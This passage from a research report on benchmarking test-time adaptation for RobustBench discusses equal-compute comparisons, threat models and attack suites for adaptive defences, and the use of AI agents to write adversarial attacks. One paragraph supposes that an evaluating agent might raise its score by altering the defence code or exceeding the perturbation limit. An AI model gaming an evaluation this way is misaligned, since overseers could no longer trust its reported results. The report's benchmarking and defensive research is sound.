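Someone with three times the computation could adapt a small network or run a larger one without adaptation, so a fair test would give both the same amount of computation. Published results allow a rough version of this test on ImageNet. One forward pass takes about 4 billion multiplications for a ResNet-50 and about 17.5 billion for a ViT-B/16. Adapting the ResNet-50 with gradient steps raises its total to about 12 billion, so the ViT-B/16 still uses somewhat more. The accuracies come from *RDumb*, with regular resets for the adapted model.

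| Test | ResNet-50, adapted | ViT-B/16, static |
|---|---|---|
| Usual continual test | 46.5% | 40.1% |
| CCC, medium | 38.9% | 42.0% |
| CCC, hard | 9.6% | 22.0% |

The adapted network wins on the usual test but loses on the two longer, more varied ones. On the hard images, the static ResNet-50 is right only 1.5% of the time, so its predictions offer little to learn from during adaptation. But CCC's difficulty levels are based on a static ResNet-50, which may favour any other network. The transformer was also trained differently, so its size doesn't explain the whole difference.

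On CIFAR-10-C, better training beats adaptation with much less computation at test time. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 86.75% with Tent, while a static PreActResNet-18 trained with AugMix and RLAT reaches 88.53%. The smaller network's forward pass needs about a tenth of the computation, or about a thirtieth per image when Tent's backward pass is counted. Adaptation might improve the smaller network further, so a protocol should test that too.

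### Repeated runs

Adapted models need more repeat runs than static ones because their failures can be rare and severe. A method that collapses in 10% of runs has a 73% chance of showing no collapse in three runs, the number that both Alfarra's and Cygert's groups used. With 20 runs, the chance falls to 12%. Each run should use a different image order and random seed, and the report should include the worst run and the number of collapses.

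A confidence interval doesn't always measure how much a result would vary if the experiment were repeated. Guha Majumdar and Saha give a 95% interval of 10.28 to 16.29 points for Tent's average gain, but they calculated it by resampling the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. The interval therefore describes how much the gain varies between those combinations. A repeat of the whole experiment could differ by much less or, if the model collapsed, by much more. They also decline to rank Tent above re-estimated statistics because the two methods' intervals overlap. Both methods received identical batches, so an interval for the difference between them would be a better test.

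### Rules for tests under attack

On the adversarial boards, the protocol also has to define the attacker. These settings would stay close to RobustBench's existing threat model:

| Question | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| What does the attacker know? | The current weights, the adaptation method and all its settings, but not future random draws |
| Which images can the attacker change? | In one test, every image in the batch, within the usual limit. In another, 5% of the batch, with accuracy measured on the rest |
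| Who moves first? | The attacker submits a batch, then the model adapts and labels it |
| What happens between attempts? | The model returns to the same starting weights |
| How does a random defence get its score? | From a fixed number of runs, with both the majority label and the worst result |

The attacker can run private copies of the defence before submitting a batch, but can't change the batch afterwards. Methods that carry updates from one batch to the next need one more test, in which ordinary batches follow malicious ones.

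If the attacker can change every image, the score should be R_separate, the stricter of the two versions of robust accuracy for a batch.

A minimum set of attacks, largely following the 2022 recommendations, would be:

1. AutoAttack's methods on the static source model, keeping the highest-loss version of each image.
2. APGD through the whole adaptation process, with BPDA and EoT where the defence needs them.
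3. An attack on the whole defence that uses only its labels.
4. Greedy Model Space Attack, for methods that learn from the test batch.
5. An attack written for the particular defence.

The anti-adversary defence could help to check whether a set of attacks is strong enough, because the defence's true robust accuracy must equal the static model's. If the attacks give the defence a higher score than that, they are too weak.

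Software could run the first four attacks the same way for many entries, but the fifth needs someone to study each defence. The main obstacle to an adversarial leaderboard for adapted models is that no standard attack works reliably across adaptive defences.

Fixed attacks can fail badly even on defences that don't adapt. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines networks with extra "dummy" classes that absorb adversarial images. The defence then converts predictions of these classes back to real labels. One such network scored 58.61% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. An attack designed for dummy classes lowered this by 26.6 points, and a longer version lowered it by another 2.5.

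### Whether AI agents could write the attacks

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They had broken thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work of designing adaptive attacks. They noticed that these attacks reuse the same components, such as a choice of loss or a way around a step that blocks gradients, so they wrote software to search for good combinations. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or slightly better. But such a search can only combine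 components that someone has supplied.

AI agents can read a defence's code and write new components. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they do this on 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives the code, a limit on the perturbation and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images that fool the defence. An attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy.

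The first version of the study split the job into four steps. The best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the table shows for how many of the 51 research defences it completed each step.

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out an attack with one gradient step | 13 |
| Carry out an attack with many steps | 11 |

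Many failures were ordinary programming problems. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. More relevant here, the agent never found a fix when a gradient existed but didn't lead to an adversarial image. Attacking an adaptive defence requires the ability to work around such misleading gradients. The attempts were cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

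Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher rates in the conference version, published in July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences. The strongest group of agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these rates probably understate what current agents can do. In 2026, *Claudini* reported that agents had written attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and proposed such automated research as a minimum standard for testing defences. That result doesn't show how well agents would do against image classifiers that adapt at test time.

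A leaderboard could get around the objection by Tramèr and colleagues by using an agent to standardise the attacker instead of the attack. The maintainers would give the same agent the same tools, computing budget and instructions for every entry, and it would write a different attack each time. Its successes would be easy to check, because anyone could run the defence on the altered images. The maintainers would have to check them on a separate copy of the defence, so that the agent couldn't raise its score by changing the code or exceeding the perturbation limit.

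The agent's failures would be harder to interpret. If it can't break a defence, the defence may be strong or the agent may have missed something, and a better agent next year could lower the score. The maintainers would need to rerun the old entries, including the slow ones, with each new agent.

The success rule in AutoAdvExBench is also too coarse for a ranking. A defence with 94% clean accuracy counts as broken only when its accuracy falls below 47%. The attack that moved the leading MeanSparse model out of first place would count as a failure, because it lowered accuracy by only about two points. Before relying on agents, the maintainers should test them on defences that experts have already re-evaluated and see whether they lower accuracy as far as the experts did. The agents may have learned about those attacks in training, so the test should also include new defences.

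Even without meeting that standard, agents could already supply some of RobustBench's external evaluations.

### Three designs for the leaderboard

The simplest change would be to add a column for adapted scores to the corruption boards, much as Schneider and colleagues proposed in 2020. Readers could then see which networks gain from adaptation. But a single column can show each network's score for only one method and one stream. If the maintainers chose re-estimated statistics and large batches of similarly corrupted images, most transformers would have no score, and the other models would be tested under the conditions that suit adaptation best. If each entrant chose the method, the scores would reflect differences between methods as well as between networks.

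A separate track could include several streams, time limits and reset rules. Researchers could also enter static models, which would allow comparisons at equal compute. The disadvantage is that the maintainers would have to run each entry many times, and few researchers might enter, since the existing corruption boards have gained no recent models. Researchers who only want to compare adaptation methods can already use TTAB.

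Leaving the leaderboard as it is would require no work and would keep the scores easy to interpret, because each would belong to a fixed model that anyone can download and retest. It would also avoid publishing adversarial scores that might fall by half after the next attack. But it would give readers no common way to compare adapted models on corrupted images, where the reasons for the admission rules don't apply.

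The corruption leaderboards should have a separate track for models that adapt at test time if someone will maintain it, because the scores are reliable once the test stream and settings are fixed. The track could start with CIFAR-10-C and a few streams. The attack leaderboards should keep their current rules until a standard procedure, with or without agents, can match the attacks that experts find. Until then, the maintainers could list adaptive defences without ranking them and show the strongest known attack on each.

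### A sample record

This record for a corruption track describes RobustBench's standard WideResNet-28-10 adapted with Tent. The adapted results and settings come from Guha Majumdar and Saha unless another source is cited. A complete test would have to fill in the missing information.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source model | "Standard" WideResNet-28-10 from the Model Zoo |
| Adaptation | Tent: statistics from each batch, and one gradient step on γ and β |
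| Test images | CIFAR-10-C, 15 types at 5 severities, 10,000 images for each combination |
| Other images used | None |
| Batch size | 200 |
| Stream | One corruption type and severity at a time; order of classes not reported |
| Resets | At each new type or severity, or every 50 batches |
| Settings | Adam optimiser, learning rate 0.001; how they were chosen not reported |
| Clean accuracy | Static 94.78%; adapted not reported |
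| Corruption accuracy | Static 73.46%; re-estimated statistics 85.63%; Tent 86.75% |
| Accuracy at severity 5 | Static 56.49%; Tent 81.42% |
| Combinations where Tent did worse than the static model | 6 of 75 |
| Stream without resets | No collapse in 256 batches of six corruption types |
| Stream with classes grouped | Not tested |
| Passes per image | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Time per image and memory | Not reported; Alfarra and colleagues measured a relative speed of 3 for Tent on a ResNet-50 |
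| Accuracy under a time limit | Not tested |
| Repeated runs | None reported |
| Accuracy under attack | Static 0.00% at the L∞ limit of 8/255; adapted not tested |
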